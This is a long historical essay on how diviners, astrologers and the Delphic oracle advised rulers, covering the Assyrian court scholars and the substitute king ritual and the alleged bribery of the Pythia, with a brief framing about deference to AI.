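# Oracles, astrologers and diviners as counsellors to rulers, and what they suggest about deference to AI

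## What divination is and how its answers reach a ruler

Divination is a set procedure for getting answers from a source that people believe knows what they cannot. The source may be a god speaking through a priestess, the stars, or the marks on a dead sheep's liver. Rulers have used divination for most of recorded history. According to Wilhelmi's *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will* (2015), the oldest surviving reference is an inscription of the 26th century BC in which Ur-Nanshe, king of Lagash in southern Mesopotamia, records choosing a priest by divination. In 44 BC the Roman statesman Cicero asked in his dialogue *On Divination* what war the Greeks had ever begun without first consulting the gods. As late as the 1980s the White House arranged parts of President Reagan's schedule on an astrologer's advice.

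The historical record of divination bears on how far people in power should defer to AI systems whose workings they cannot follow. Hong, in *Divination* (2025), notes that some anthropologists call big data and algorithmic prediction "divination" when they want to cast doubt on them. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the older practice was.

Cicero defines divination as the foresight and knowledge of future events. That is too narrow for politics, because rulers asked at least as often whether a god approved of something, as Ur-Nanshe did when vetting a candidate. Hong offers two definitions, one limited to communication with gods and a wider one that covers all customary methods of getting information that are implausible by the standards of modern science. The wider one includes astrology and the Chinese *Yijing*, which need no god. But a king without modern science could not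 have used that definition, and the history of his decisions has to start from what he and his court believed.

An *oracle* is a place, person or device that answers questions put to a god or spirit, and the word also covers the answer itself. An *omen* is an event that people read as a message about the future or about a god's approval, and a *portent* is an omen that concerns the state. The *diviner* performs the procedure or reads the signs. The *interpreter*, who may be the diviner or an untrained courtier, turns an obscure answer into advice. These labels are modern. Neither Sumerian nor Akkadian, the main written languages of Mesopotamia, had a word for "omen" or "oracle", as Maul points out in *Divination Culture and the Handling of the Future* (2007). Assyriologists use "omen" for sentences of the form "if x, then y", which Babylonian scribes also used for laws and medical diagnoses.

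### Kinds of answer

In Cicero's dialogue, his brother Quintus separates divination that depends on art, such as the reading of entrails, lightning or stars, from divination that depends on nature, meaning dreams and frenzy. Modern scholars keep the division but call the two kinds *technical* and *inspired*. In technical divination, a trained reader applies rules to signs, as in extispicy, the reading of a sacrificed animal's entrails, especially its liver. In inspired divination, a person receives a message from a god and speaks it, as the priestess at Delphi did for Apollo. Hong reports that Plato preferred the inspired kind because he thought humans were prone to error when reading divine signs. A suspicious king might have preferred the technical kind because a second expert could examine the same liver but could not check what the priestess had heard.

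The methods also differ in who starts the exchange. Wilhelmi uses the Latin terms *omina impetrativa* for signs that someone asks for within a ritual and *omina oblativa* for signs that appear unasked, such as an eclipse or a deformed lamb. A solicited sign shows the ruler whether a god approves of a particular plan, while an unsolicited one shows only that good or bad fortune is coming. Babylonians hardly ever treated that outcome as fixed, and they had prayers, sacrifices and incantations for changing a god's mind. I think unsolicited signs are politically more awkward for a ruler. He chooses the subject when he asks a question, but an eclipse lets an astrologer raise other subjects, including the ruler's own conduct.

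Astrology is a technical method, and astrologers offered rulers two services. One was reading *horoscopes*, charts of the heavens at a given moment, usually a birth, from which they made predictions about a person. Cicero credits the Chaldeans, the astrologers of Babylonia, with a science of this sort. Horoscopes came fairly late. Maul dates the earliest cuneiform records of star positions at a child's birth to the fifth century BC. The main Babylonian collection of sky omens was compiled many centuries earlier, and it dealt with kings, harvests and armies.

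Astrologers also chose dates. In *electional astrology* the client has already decided what to do, and the astrologer compares the charts for the available days and hours until he finds one that favours, for example, a coronation or the departure of an army. Lists of lucky and unlucky days are older and simpler. By the late second millennium BC Mesopotamian scribes had tables giving the months that suited building a house. Electional advice can matter more than it appears to, because an astrologer who finds no good hour for an army to leave before snow closes the passes has stopped the campaign. The advice is also very hard to test, since a government signs a given treaty only once and nobody sees how it would have gone at another hour.

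### From question to act

A ruler's question passes through several people before he decides. Someone frames the question, a source gives a sign, a diviner reads it, an interpreter turns the reading into advice, and the ruler acts or does not. This leaves room for others to influence the decision. Suppose a king whose chancellor wants war is wondering whether to march on a rebellious hill town. He orders an extispicy, in which the diviner will count the favourable marks on a sheep's liver against the unfavourable ones and report a yes or a no.

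A king may be unsure whether to march or to bargain, but the chancellor who drafts the question for the diviner may ask only whether the king will take the town if he marches this month. A yes would not show whether sending an envoy would have worked as well. The chancellor can also ask again. Maul (2015), in *Telling the Future*, describes how Mesopotamian courts resubmitted rejected plans in slightly altered form. He thinks the practice was healthy because it sent the planners back to the parts they had disagreed about. But asking repeatedly also makes it more likely that a plan will get a yes by chance. If yes and no are equally likely and each reading is independent of the last, a plan submitted three times has a chance of 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight, of getting at least one yes, and the king may hear only about that reading.

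Next comes the sheep. Undamaged organs counted as favourable, so a steward who owes the chancellor a favour can pick an animal from the healthiest flock, and nobody has tampered with the liver. (With unsolicited signs the corresponding trick is silence. A watchman sees the eclipse and sends no report.)

A diviner may find five good marks, five bad ones and one that he cannot place. If he wants to keep his post, he can look at the doubtful mark until it seems good to him, without ever lying. Honest diviners can also misread a mark. Wilhelmi writes that Assyrian scholars could neither memorise the omen collections nor carry them about, and that their memory of what they had seen could fade before they reached the relevant tablet.

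The diviner reports only the word "favourable". The chancellor, acting as interpreter, tells the king that the god has given him the town, but leaves out that the answer applied only to this month. The army takes six weeks to muster, so the answer no longer applies by the time the king can attack.

The king himself introduces the last distortion. He has forgotten two unfavourable answers about the same town from a year ago, and calling off a march he has already announced would do him more harm than going. He could have stood beside the altar throughout and seen nothing improper. Each of these distortions calls for a different check: a review of how the question was worded, control over the choice of animal, a second reader who does not know the first one's result, a report in the diviner's own words rather than the chancellor's, and a file of past answers.

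### Why a liver outranks a minister

A king discounts a minister's advice to go to war if he knows the minister has land on the frontier or a son who needs a command. Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental work of judging whether to believe what other people tell us. Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, use it to explain why so many societies have accepted divination, oaths and ordeals as ways of settling what is true. Boyer (2020) develops the argument about diviners more fully in *Why divination?*, where he describes their "ostensive detachment", meaning that they demonstrate to their audience that what they utter does not come from them. Nobody at court drew the marks on the liver, so people think the verdict is less likely than other statements to reflect anyone's intentions or interests. Boyer thinks this is enough to give divination an advantage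 over other sources of information.

A listener wants competence as well as impartiality, and Hong stresses competence. Here too a god has the advantage over a minister, because a god is supposed to be able to see what will happen next year. Gods did have interests of their own, and Hong notes that people in many societies bribed them or tried to coerce them. But a god who wanted incense was not trying to become governor of the province under discussion, which was the kind of interest a king had to worry about.

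I think the trouble with this trust is that it spreads beyond the sign. The people who word the question and give the final advice have interests of their own, such as lands and sons, but the audience trusts them too because nobody has tampered with the liver. When divination disappoints, people then tend to blame individual diviners rather than the procedure. According to Maul, Babylonian texts often doubt the competence of particular diviners, but none challenges divination itself. In Cicero's dialogue, Quintus gives the classic defence that doctors and ships' pilots also make mistakes, and nobody denies that medicine is an art. That is a fair reply if diviners do better than guesswork, which is the point in dispute.

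Boyer's second explanation concerns the use of divination in collective decisions. Because none of the parties wrote the verdict, it gives them a version of events that most can accept without losing much. He has in mind small communities, where the issue may be who caused a neighbour's misfortune. The idea seems to apply to a court split into factions too, although there one party, the ruler, can execute the others.

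### Who was using whom

There are three competing readings of this history. The first is that diviners manipulated rulers, for themselves or for whoever paid them, as in the example of the invented chancellor. The second is that rulers did the manipulating. They had already made up their minds and wanted *legitimation*, which means getting others to accept a decision or a ruler by appealing to an authority they accept. Boyer argues in *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* that politicians do the same today when they invoke "the science" to avoid responsibility and conflict. The third is that both sides believed in the procedure, and their belief limited what either could get away with.

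A single story can have several explanations. Hong quotes the official history of China's Eastern Han dynasty, in which its founder, the future Guangwu Emperor, tells a general that he dreamed of riding a red dragon into the sky and woke with his heart racing. The general replies that Heaven's mandate, the right to rule, has stirred his soul, then discusses making him emperor with the other generals. Guangwu may have invented the dream, or the general may have used it to push a cautious Guangwu to take the throne. Both may have been sincere. A later historian may also have made up the scene to justify the dynasty, which Hong says historians had reason to do.

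The best way I can see to tell the readings apart is to look at the trouble and losses a ruler accepted. A ruler who only wants public cover has no motive to seek a second opinion in secret, or to drop a plan he likes because of a bad answer that nobody else has heard. A ruler controlled by a diviner should be making choices that help the diviner's patron and hurt himself. Maul thinks that kings, at least in Mesopotamia, believed in divination and were constrained by it. He argues that they submitted their plans knowing the verdict might go against them, and that a bad verdict gave a small circle of advisers an opening to question the king's conduct. He concedes that detailed evidence of those conversations is mostly missing. He also treats Mesopotamia's three thousand years of dominance as proof that decisions made this way were effective, which is a weaker argument because neighbours such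 as the Hittites kept omen collections too.

The readings can also overlap. Hong's main objection to scholars who explain divination purely by its social uses is that legitimation works only if the audience believes in the method. A king who trusts the method can still cheat on a particular occasion. In *Ancient Divination and Experience* (2019), the classicists Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow make a related complaint that work on the ancient world, by emphasizing social and political function, risks hiding the people who consulted the gods and their experience of doing so.

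### The cases that survive

Most of the evidence comes from writers who had a reason to tell the story, and they preferred predictions that came true. Hong and a colleague measured the effect using predictions of an unborn child's sex, which guessing gets right about half the time. They collected these predictions from Chinese oracle bones, dynastic histories, encyclopedias and local gazetteers, and about 90 per cent were right. If the diviners were guessing, a correct prediction was nine times as likely as a wrong one to end up in the texts. Predictions about wars and reigns have no known base rate, so nobody can correct for the selection in the same way. The bias may well be worse there, since a chronicler writing after a battle knows which prophecies came true.

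Scandals distort the record in another direction, because a bribed priestess or an astrologer on trial was more likely to be written about than a routine consultation about when to repair a temple. Counting scandals will therefore overstate how often the procedure was corrupt. Working archives are better because clerks kept the dull letters too, but they also have gaps. The large find at Nineveh of diviners' reports to Assyrian kings consists of what scholars sent to the palace. Wilhelmi notes that no larger private archives on the scholars' side have been found. The wooden writing boards have rotted, and what the king and his advisers said to each other in person is lost.

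## Assyrian court scholars, omen reports and the substitute king

The diviners who sent reports to the palace at Nineveh, in what is now northern Iraq, belonged to a larger staff of scholars. They served Esarhaddon, who ruled Assyria from 680 to 669 BC, and then his son Assurbanipal. Assyria was then the strongest state in the Near East. Radner, in *The Assyrian King and His Scholars*, estimates that about 1,300 letters and reports survive. She warns that these are only part of two kings' correspondence, and only with their Assyrian and Babylonian experts. The letters fill the tenth volume of a modern edition, the State Archives of Assyria (SAA). Historians cite them by volume and number, so SAA 10 1 is the first letter in volume 10.

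A tablet from shortly after 671 BC lists 36 scholars at court in five professions:

| Profession | Main work | On the court list | Letters in SAA 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrologers | Watching the sky and reading its omens | 7 | 134 |
| Exorcists | Rituals against illness and evil omens | 9 | 129 |
| Liver-readers | Extispicy | 5 | 12 |
| Physicians | Medical treatment | 9 | 24 |
| Lamenters | Chants to calm angry gods | 6 | 9 |

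The letter counts are totals from the chapter headings in Oracc, the online edition. They leave out 38 letters from two chief scribes and 24 from Mar-Issar, Esarhaddon's agent in Babylonia. They also understate the liver-readers' work, because their questions to the sun god are in a separate volume, SAA 4.

The same tablet also lists six Egyptians and three bird watchers. The bird watchers' craft came from northern Syria and Anatolia. They observed a fixed area of sky for a fixed time and combined the birds' movements into a single yes or no, much as a liver-reader combined the marks on a liver. A king who doubted his liver-readers could in principle have asked the same question of people with different training.

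### From a sign to a written omen

A scholar reporting a sign had to connect what someone had seen with an entry in the omen collections. After a raven dropped something into a building, Esarhaddon asked the astrologer Balasî about it. Balasî replied with a selection of bird omens. The raven was a sign of profits, while a falcon that lost its prey to another falcon was a sign of a death.

The king depended on Balasî to choose the omen entries that fitted. A palace servant could confirm that a raven had dropped something, but only someone who knew the collections could tell whether a less favourable entry fitted equally well. Observations were easier to check. In 670 BC the chief scribe Issar-šumu-ereš wrote a letter (SAA 10 23) refuting someone's sighting of Mercury, a dispute other astrologers could settle by looking at the horizon. Some Chinese emperors later made this kind of rivalry official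 by keeping two observatories.

Scholars also advised on matters other than prediction, including the calendar. Assyrian months followed the moon, so the court occasionally had to add a month to keep the calendar in line with the solar year, and it relied on its scholars to say when. In 670 BC the chief exorcist, Marduk-šakin-šumi, recommended an extra sixth month just before the autumn festival in Babylon. Oracc's *Lamentation & ritual* describes the rush to postpone the ceremonies. The news reached Babylon late, and Mar-Issar had to explain that he had stopped the rites only after the sixth day.

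### Putting a question to the sun god

Taylor, in *Consensus decision-making in divination*, interviewed the Assyriologist Parsa Daneshmand about how an extispicy worked. The client's yes-or-no question was written on a clay tablet, which the diviner placed before the god. The diviner then counted the good and bad marks. A large majority either way decided the answer, and a rough balance called for another reading. If the liver had either of two special marks, *niphu* or *pitrushtu*, the diviner was to repeat the reading even when favourable signs heavily outnumbered the others.

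Daneshmand thinks this rule reflects a council of gods who decided by consensus, so that one objection could block a plan. The prayers do address a group, and in an Old Babylonian one the diviner calls on Shamash, the sun god and lord of judgment, along with Adad, Sin, Ishara and Nergal. But Daneshmand concedes that no text ties a particular god to a particular mark, so the voting is his reconstruction. In practice, when a liver gave a doubtful result, the diviner repeated the reading with another sheep.

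How long an answer stayed valid depended on the danger. In letters from Mari, a Syrian kingdom of the early second millennium BC, answers about harvesting or seizing a city under threat held for three days, while an answer about a safe city normally held for a month. The governor of Qattunan once asked about his city's safety for a month and got an unfavourable result. He then asked about 15 days and got a favourable one. Asking about a shorter period can be sensible, because a city may be safe for two weeks but not for four, but it also gives the asker a second chance at a favourable answer. The letter alone does not show which reason the governor had.

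Esarhaddon used queries mainly to find out whom he could trust. His older brothers had murdered their father, Sennacherib, in a temple in 681 BC after Sennacherib passed over one of them for the succession. According to Radner's *The Trials of Esarhaddon*, he then routinely asked the gods whether courtiers, officials and members of his own family meant to harm him. Ten of these "insurrection queries" survive (SAA 4 139–148). He also asked about appointments. One query concerned his son Sin-nadin-apli as a possible heir, but in 672 BC he made Assurbanipal crown prince of Assyria. The liver omen may have been unfavourable, or he may have changed his mind.

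### The substitute king

Scholars could try to avert some of the threats they saw in omens. An eclipse could mean that the king was going to die, and the Assyrians had a ritual in which somebody else died in his place.

The scholars first had to agree that the eclipse threatened the king. They then chose a substitute. In Radner's account, the ideal candidate was a man with too little understanding to grasp why he had been chosen. The substitute sat on the throne with a queen beside him, wore the king's clothes, ate his meals and slept in his bed for up to a hundred days. The real king stayed out of sight, and the few people who dealt with him addressed him as "the farmer". At the end of the term the court killed the substitute to make sure that the death predicted by the omen fell on him.

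The substitute was as much a prisoner as a king. According to *The Concept and Reality of the Substitute King in Mesopotamia and Iran*, bodyguards could make up more than a third of his entourage. His queen died as well as him, and the Akkadian phrase for his death was that he "went to his fate".

SAA 10 1–3 document one performance of the ritual, in either 679 or 674 BC. In the first letter, dated to the 15th day of the sixth month, five scholars write about enthroning a substitute. They include the chief scribe Nabu-zeru-lešir, the king's exorcist and a lamenter, so no single profession was responsible for the decision. By the 25th day of the ninth month, about 98 days later, Nabu-zeru-lešir and the exorcist are writing about the burial. This fits the hundred-day rule but is weak evidence for it, since modern editors assigned the dates and may have had the rule in mind. In SAA 10 4, Issar-šumu-ereš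 reports a substitute taking the throne in Akkad, in Babylonia.

SAA 10 2 falls in between, two months after the enthronement. In it Nabu-zeru-lešir tells the king that the substitute has revealed a conspiracy. The substitute might easily have overheard things while on the throne, and if he had guessed how his reign would end, he had little to lose by naming people. Somebody at court may instead have given him the story. Esarhaddon was in hiding, and the accusation reached him in the chief scribe's words.

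The best-known substitute was Damqî, whose father held a high religious office in Akkad. Mar-Issar wrote to the king that Damqî, who had ruled Assyria, Babylonia and all the countries, had died with his queen as a substitute. Universität Hamburg (2024) dates Damqî's reign to the end of 671 BC and describes the royal funeral the court gave the couple. It names Assurbanipal as the letter's recipient, but Esarhaddon was still king in 671, and *Prophets and Prophecy in the Ancient Near East* (Nissinen, 2003) names Esarhaddon.

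Damqî was the heir of an important Babylonian family, whereas Radner describes the ideal substitute as a simple-minded nobody. Universität Hamburg presumes that the court picked him because of his father's power. If so, someone used an eclipse to get rid of him, then gave him a state funeral. His selection is the clearest hint in these letters that people bent a ritual for political ends, though the motive is a modern guess. Officials may instead have thought that a man of rank made a more convincing king for the gods to kill.

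Esarhaddon went through the ritual three times between 671 and 669 BC, which Radner estimates took him out of action for close to a year. The performances began on the 14th or 15th of a lunar month, when the moon is full and a lunar eclipse is possible. Scholars could not choose when an eclipse happened, but they could choose how seriously to take it. The government kept going because Assurbanipal and his brother Shamash-shum-ukin, crown prince of Babylon, took over their father's duties. Esarhaddon came out of the third seclusion alive and died about six weeks later, on the way to Egypt. His survival through each hundred-day term is very weak evidence that the ritual worked, because even a sick king will usually live through a given hundred days.

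### The prophecy for Sasî

The most dangerous divine message of Esarhaddon's reign came from a god whose favour he had sought. At the start of 671 BC, on his way to Egypt, he stopped at Harran, a city sacred to the moon god Sin. He put on the god's crowns there and received a prophecy that he would conquer the world. His army then took Memphis, the Egyptian capital. The source for this story is a letter sent to Assurbanipal some years later, after Egypt had fallen, so the writer may have embellished the prophecy to fit the outcome.

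Radner suggests a medical reason for Esarhaddon's interest in Harran. He had a severe skin condition, and Assyrians believed that the moon god punished people with incurable skin disease. She thinks he built a shrine in Harran to win the god over. But his visit also let people see his illness, and a king of Assyria had to be physically perfect.

Later that year a woman near Harran fell into ecstasy and spoke for Nusku, the moon god's son. "Kingship belongs to Sasî," she announced, and the god would destroy the name and seed of Sennacherib, meaning Esarhaddon and his sons. Radner argues that people took the message seriously because the fall of Egypt had just shown Harran's oracle to be trustworthy. By honouring Harran and benefiting from its approval, Esarhaddon had made its other messages more credible too.

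Nobody knows who Sasî was. Radner thinks he must have had royal blood, perhaps through Sennacherib's father Sargon, since otherwise nobody could have considered him for the throne. His followers included the chief eunuch, Assur-nasir, who was probably commanding the army in Egypt. They swore oaths to Sasî as if he were already king, and he kept the prophetess in his house.

The plotters also wanted technical divination on their side. A diviner wrote to Esarhaddon (SAA 10 179) that conspirators had brought him to Sin's temple in Harran and made him ask the gods, "Will the chief eunuch take the kingship?" The answer was yes. Radner understands this to mean that the chief eunuch, Assur-nasir, would challenge Esarhaddon on behalf of another claimant, although a later chief eunuch did take the throne for himself. The answer was wrong on either reading.

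It is hard to know how much of this letter to believe. A diviner surrounded by armed men who wanted a yes could say yes regardless of what he saw. When he wrote to Esarhaddon, he had an equally strong reason to say the session was forced. But he did tell the king what had been asked and who had asked it, which Esarhaddon could not have learned from any examination of the sheep.

Esarhaddon waited while denunciations came in, and in the tenth month of 671 BC he began his second seclusion of the year. Radner points out that hiding also protected him from assassins. When the seclusion ended, he began a purge. Livius' *ABC 14 (Esarhaddon Chronicle)*, a translation of a Babylonian chronicle, records in a single line that the king killed many officers. The purge did so much damage that the state, which normally named each year after an official, chose no one for the first months of the new year.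 The fate of Sasî and the prophetess is unknown, but Radner thinks they were probably executed.

The temple at Harran was unharmed. Esarhaddon's successors favoured it greatly, and one of his sons became a priest there. The court could dismiss the woman as a false prophet without doubting that Sin and Nusku spoke, which fits Maul's observation that Babylonians blamed diviners rather than divination. Another prophetess soon spoke for the goddess Ishtar of Arbela, promising Esarhaddon that he would eat and drink in safety.

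### Checking the experts

Esarhaddon's main protection against hostile prophecy was an oath. In 672 BC, when he named Assurbanipal as heir, he bound subjects across the empire to a covenant before the gods. *Creating an Empire of Informers* (Tushingham 2024) shows that the covenant required people to watch one another for disloyalty and report it. The court scholars swore the oath too. It covered any prophecy that gave the throne to another man, and most of what historians know about Sasî comes from letters by people reporting as they had sworn to.

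This check worked in 671, but people could also use reports to hurt their neighbours. Radner notes that letters of accusation, full of declarations of love for the king, reached him in unmatched numbers during the crisis. Tushingham treats the ancient Story of Ahiqar, which features a wrongful accusation, as a literary response to this system.

Repeating a reading protected against a misread or ambiguous liver, but not against diviners who had agreed on an answer beforehand. A king worried about such collusion could separate the diviners.

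Suppose the king splits his liver-readers into three groups, gives each its own sheep and keeps them from talking. If livers have no connection with the future and each reading is equally likely to come out yes or no, the chance that all three groups say yes is (1/2)³, or one in eight, and the chance that all three say no is the same. They therefore agree one time in four. Keeping the groups apart prevents them from conspiring, but their agreement is not evidence that the answer is true, because worthless readings would agree this often too.

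The result gets worse if the diviners know what the king hopes to hear. Suppose each of the three groups gives the welcome answer 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all three agree is then 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52 per cent, and nearly all of that agreement is on the answer the king wanted. The king receives three opinions that look independent but reflect his own, even though nobody has conspired. Keeping the groups apart does not help, but hiding the king's preference from them would.

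Giving all three groups the same liver would test how consistently they read it. They would probably agree more often, since they had learned the same rules from the same books. High agreement would then show that the rules were clear, which matters if the worry is a careless or bribed reader, but it wouldn't show that the liver had anything to do with the town the king wants to attack. If the king also calls for new sheep whenever the groups disagree, he will eventually get a unanimous answer, after four rounds on average in the even-chance case.

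### How far the scholars steered Esarhaddon

The seclusions are the strongest evidence that scholars could make a king act against his own interests. His troops won their first battle in Egypt in the fourth month of 671 BC. Eleven days later he gave up his clothes, his bed and his public role for a hundred days. A ruler who used omens only for show would have had good reason to appear in public and take credit for the victory. The second seclusion is weaker evidence, because by then he knew of the plot and had reasons to hide that were unrelated to omens. Illness may have made him more willing to accept both seclusions.

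Daneshmand argues that kings consulted diviners to avoid sole responsibility for their decisions. He points out that royal commands in Assyria already came out of discussion with advisers, and that extispicy gave this discussion a ritual form. This seems right for wars and appointments, but it fits the queries about insurrection less well, since a king who suspects his own family wants information more than he wants to share responsibility.

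The scholars influenced Esarhaddon but also feared him. One physician admitted in a letter that he couldn't identify the king's disease, even though the king kept asking why there was no diagnosis or cure. Radner thinks the doctors were reluctant to name the skin condition, and a name could have marked the king as cursed by the moon god and unfit to rule. The physician may therefore have been giving the safest answer, rather than candidly admitting ignorance to an absolute ruler. Scholars were willing to press the king on smaller matters, and when he shut himself away and refused food, they wrote to coax him out.

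The scholars could not leave work without permission. *A Moment's Relief, Please* (Parpola 1993) translates a letter in which the chief liver-reader and two colleagues tell the king that they have rites to perform elsewhere and nobody will release them. They ask him to order a man called Sasî to let them go. The name was common, so this Sasî may not have been the pretender.

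## Consulting Delphi and the charges that its priestess was bribed

Assyrian kings kept their scholars at court and could refuse them leave. Greek cities also had diviners, mostly to read animal livers on military campaigns. For a large question, such as whether to go to war, they might send envoys to Delphi, a sanctuary in central Greece where the god Apollo spoke through a priestess called the Pythia. Rival cities consulted her and none employed her, which gave her answers some independence from the politicians who asked for them. It also meant that the people who had to act on an answer had not seen how it was produced.

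### How a consultation worked

The Pythia was an older woman of blameless life from a local peasant family, according to Krikona's *A New Political Order in the Late Sixth Century BC Athens* (2024). She sat on a tripod in a closed inner room of the temple, over an opening in the ground. In legend, Apollo had killed a serpent there, and fumes from its rotting body put her into a trance.

Private people as well as governments could consult the oracle on appointed days, after paying a fee and making a sacrifice. *The Tradition of Hippias' Expulsion from Athens* (Forrest, 1969) leaves open whether these days came once a month or only once a year in the late sixth century BC. Because there were so few, consulting early was valuable, and favoured cities held a right to do so, called *promanteia*. In the early 440s a Spartan army put the Delphians back in control of their shrine, and an Athenian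 army soon afterwards handed it to Athens' ally Phocis. Each city took *promanteia* for itself while it could, as *Divination, Royalty and Insecurity in Classical Sparta* (Powell, 2009) recounts. The Spartans recorded their right on one side of a bronze wolf, and the Athenians carved theirs on the other.

Historians disagree about how much of an answer was the Pythia's own. She may have spoken the words that envoys took home, or men at the shrine may have arranged her utterances and put them into verse. The bribery stories support the view that her own words counted, since the accused nearly always targeted the priestess. But in one story the accused worked through a powerful Delphian, so the men around her could put pressure on her whether or not they edited what she said.

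Official envoys carried the answer home, and the poet Theognis warned them neither to add to the god's words nor to take anything away. At Sparta the envoys served the two kings, who also kept the written answers, so a king could produce an oracle that nobody else had heard of. After an earthquake in about 465 BC the Messenian helots, the Spartans' serfs, rebelled and held out for years on Mount Ithome. The Spartans eventually let them go, citing an oracle about releasing "the suppliant of Zeus" that they had supposedly possessed for some time. Powell suspects fraud, because the oracle turned a humiliating failure into an act of piety and nobody could say when the Pythia had given it.

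### The exiles who built the temple

Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation) gives the fullest account of a bribed answer. In 514 BC two Athenians, Harmodius and Aristogeiton, killed the brother of the tyrant Hippias, whose rule then grew harsher. His enemies in exile included the Alcmaeonids, a rich and distinguished family. They and other exiles fortified Lipsydrium, north of Athens, but suffered a heavy defeat. The Alcmaeonids then took a contract from the Amphictyons, the league of Greek peoples that ran the sanctuary, to build a new temple of Apollo to replace the one that burned down in 548. The contract specified tufa, a cheap stone, but the family built the front in Parian marble.

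Herodotus reports an Athenian claim that the Alcmaeonids bribed the Pythia to tell any Spartan who consulted her, on public or private business, to set Athens free. She kept repeating the command, and the Spartans eventually sent an army under Anchimolius, a citizen of repute, even though Hippias and his family were their close friends. Herodotus explains that the god's will "weighed with them more than the will of man".

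The first expedition failed. In 510 the Spartans sent another by land under their king Cleomenes. It scattered Hippias's Thessalian cavalry, killing more than forty, and trapped the tyrant's family behind an old wall on the Acropolis. Herodotus thinks the siege would have failed, because the family had plenty of food and drink and the Spartans meant to stay only a few days. The oracle had brought the Spartans to Athens, but they succeeded through luck, when they caught the family's children on their way out of the country and the tyrants agreed to leave Attica.

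The Spartans later learned of the plot. They were angry that they had driven out their own friends, and angrier that the Athenians had shown them no gratitude. Cleomenes had also brought home a collection of oracles that Hippias's family had left in the temple on the Acropolis. In it the Spartans read that the Athenians would do them many injuries. Although they had just discovered that interested parties had tampered with one oracle, they accepted these from the family with the most to gain from a quarrel between Sparta and Athens. In about 503, on Forrest's dating, they proposed to an assembly of their allies that Hippias should have his tyranny back, since they had expelled him only on orders falsely attributed to the god. The allies were not persuaded.

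### Bribery, gratitude or a Spartan excuse

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BC work ascribed to Aristotle, gives a different account of the money. In it, the Alcmaeonids also take the temple contract, but they use the advance paid to contractors to get Spartan help and fund a war. One ancient commentator writes that they received ten talents and spent three on the temple and seven on soldiers.

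Forrest thinks the *Constitution* misreads Herodotus, who had said that the Alcmaeonids were already wealthy, and combines this misreading with a story current in the 350s that they had borrowed from Delphi to hire Spartan mercenaries. Mercenaries and loans from temple treasuries were familiar in the fourth century, when, in his words, "revolution by oracle was rare", so writers explained the Spartan army in the terms of their own day. Krikona also rejects the embezzlement, arguing that the family must have kept its fortune in exile and used it to pay for the temple.

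The *Constitution* adds that Hippias's family was friendly with Argos, Sparta's old enemy. If that troubled the Spartans, they had a reason of their own for invading, and Apollo's command let them turn on their friends with a clear conscience. But they sent a second army after the first had failed, which suggests that the command was more than a pretext. Both motives may have played a part, and we cannot tell from the sources which mattered more.

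The bribe is the shakiest part of the story. Herodotus presents the temple contract as one of the Alcmaeonids' schemes against the tyrants but never explains how the marble helped them. Forrest proposes that Herodotus had two versions of one event. In one, the Pythia helped the Alcmaeonids out of gratitude for the temple, and in the other she did it for money. Krikona's account is close to the gratitude version, since in it the Pythia gives the Spartans ultimatums in return for the building.

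It is also unclear who made the accusation. Forrest doubts that it was the Athenians, most of whom credited their freedom to Harmodius and Aristogeiton, not to the Alcmaeonids or the Spartans. The story would have suited the Spartans, who disliked the Alcmaeonids, had no interest in the two assassins, admired their own piety and needed an excuse for wanting Hippias back. Forrest therefore accepts an old proposal to change "Athenians" to "Lacedaemonians", meaning Spartans, in Herodotus's text. His argument is ingenious, but he alters the evidence to fit his theory. Mari (2022), in *À l'abri d'Apollon*, raises the possibility that the accusation took shape at Delphi. Delphians who resented the family's influence would have had a motive, and they were better placed than anyone in Athens or Sparta to know, or to claim to know, what had passed between the family and the priestess.

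Krikona gives another reason to doubt that Athenians generally thought the Pythia could be bribed. When they reorganised their citizen body in 508/7, they had Apollo choose, through the Pythia, the ten heroes the new tribes would be named after. They also built a splendid treasury in the sanctuary. People who had benefited from a bribe might not have minded it, but these acts look more like thanks to a god they trusted.

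The dates are also a problem, because there was too little time to build the temple between the defeat at Lipsydrium, which Krikona puts in 513, and the fall of Hippias. The Delphians were raising money by 526, and the style of the sculpture may point to a date not much later. Forrest therefore suspects that the family signed the contract about a decade before Lipsydrium and that Herodotus compressed the sequence to make a better story. In Krikona's account, the Alcmaeonids instead paid to finish a half-built temple, which was complete in about 506. Some of the marble may have been on site early enough to show their generosity.

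The repeated command has the same problem. Forrest asks how long the Spartans would have taken to tire of it. If the Pythia sat once a year, they can have heard it only two or three times before they sent Anchimolius. If she sat every month, they could have heard it twenty times or more. Either way, the repetition should have impressed them less than it did, because further answers from one priestess who had made up her mind, for whatever reason, add no evidence to the first.

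It mattered little to the Spartans whether the Alcmaeonids had bribed the priestess or won her favour by giving Apollo's temple a marble front. Either way, a family with a private quarrel had got the god to order the Spartan army into Attica. The marble was also safer for the family than a bribe, because they had no need to hide a magnificent gift to Apollo.

### Kings made and unmade by the Pythia

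The other well-known cases all concern the Spartan kingship. Sparta had two kings, from separate families that both claimed descent from Heracles, the son of Zeus, and Delphi's approval for their authority. Powell thinks they made these claims to protect an office that many Spartans distrusted. The claims also made the kings vulnerable, because a rival could bring one down by obtaining a contrary oracle from Apollo.

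Cleomenes used this against his fellow king Demaratus in about 491 BC. The two had fallen out over a campaign at Eleusis and then over the island of Aegina, which had sided with Persia. According to Herodotus, Cleomenes made a deal with Leotychides, a member of Demaratus's family, who would support him against the Aeginetans in return for becoming king. Leotychides then swore that Demaratus was not the son of the late King Ariston. He cited as evidence that when a servant told Ariston he had a son, the king counted the months and swore in front of the magistrates that the child was not his.

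The Spartans could not agree whether Demaratus was Ariston's son, so they decided to ask Delphi. Cleomenes had already won over Cobon, a very influential Delphian, and Cobon persuaded the Pythia, Periallus, to say what Cleomenes wanted. When the envoys put the question to her, she said that Demaratus was not Ariston's son. The answer was easy to corrupt because the question allowed only a yes or a no, one woman gave the reply, and no later event could show that she was wrong.

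Herodotus writes only that Cobon "persuaded" her. In the Perseids translation of Pausanias's *Description of Greece*, a travel book from the second century AD, Cleomenes bribes her. The story may have become simpler in the retelling, and an influential neighbour could also have persuaded her with threats or with favours other than money.

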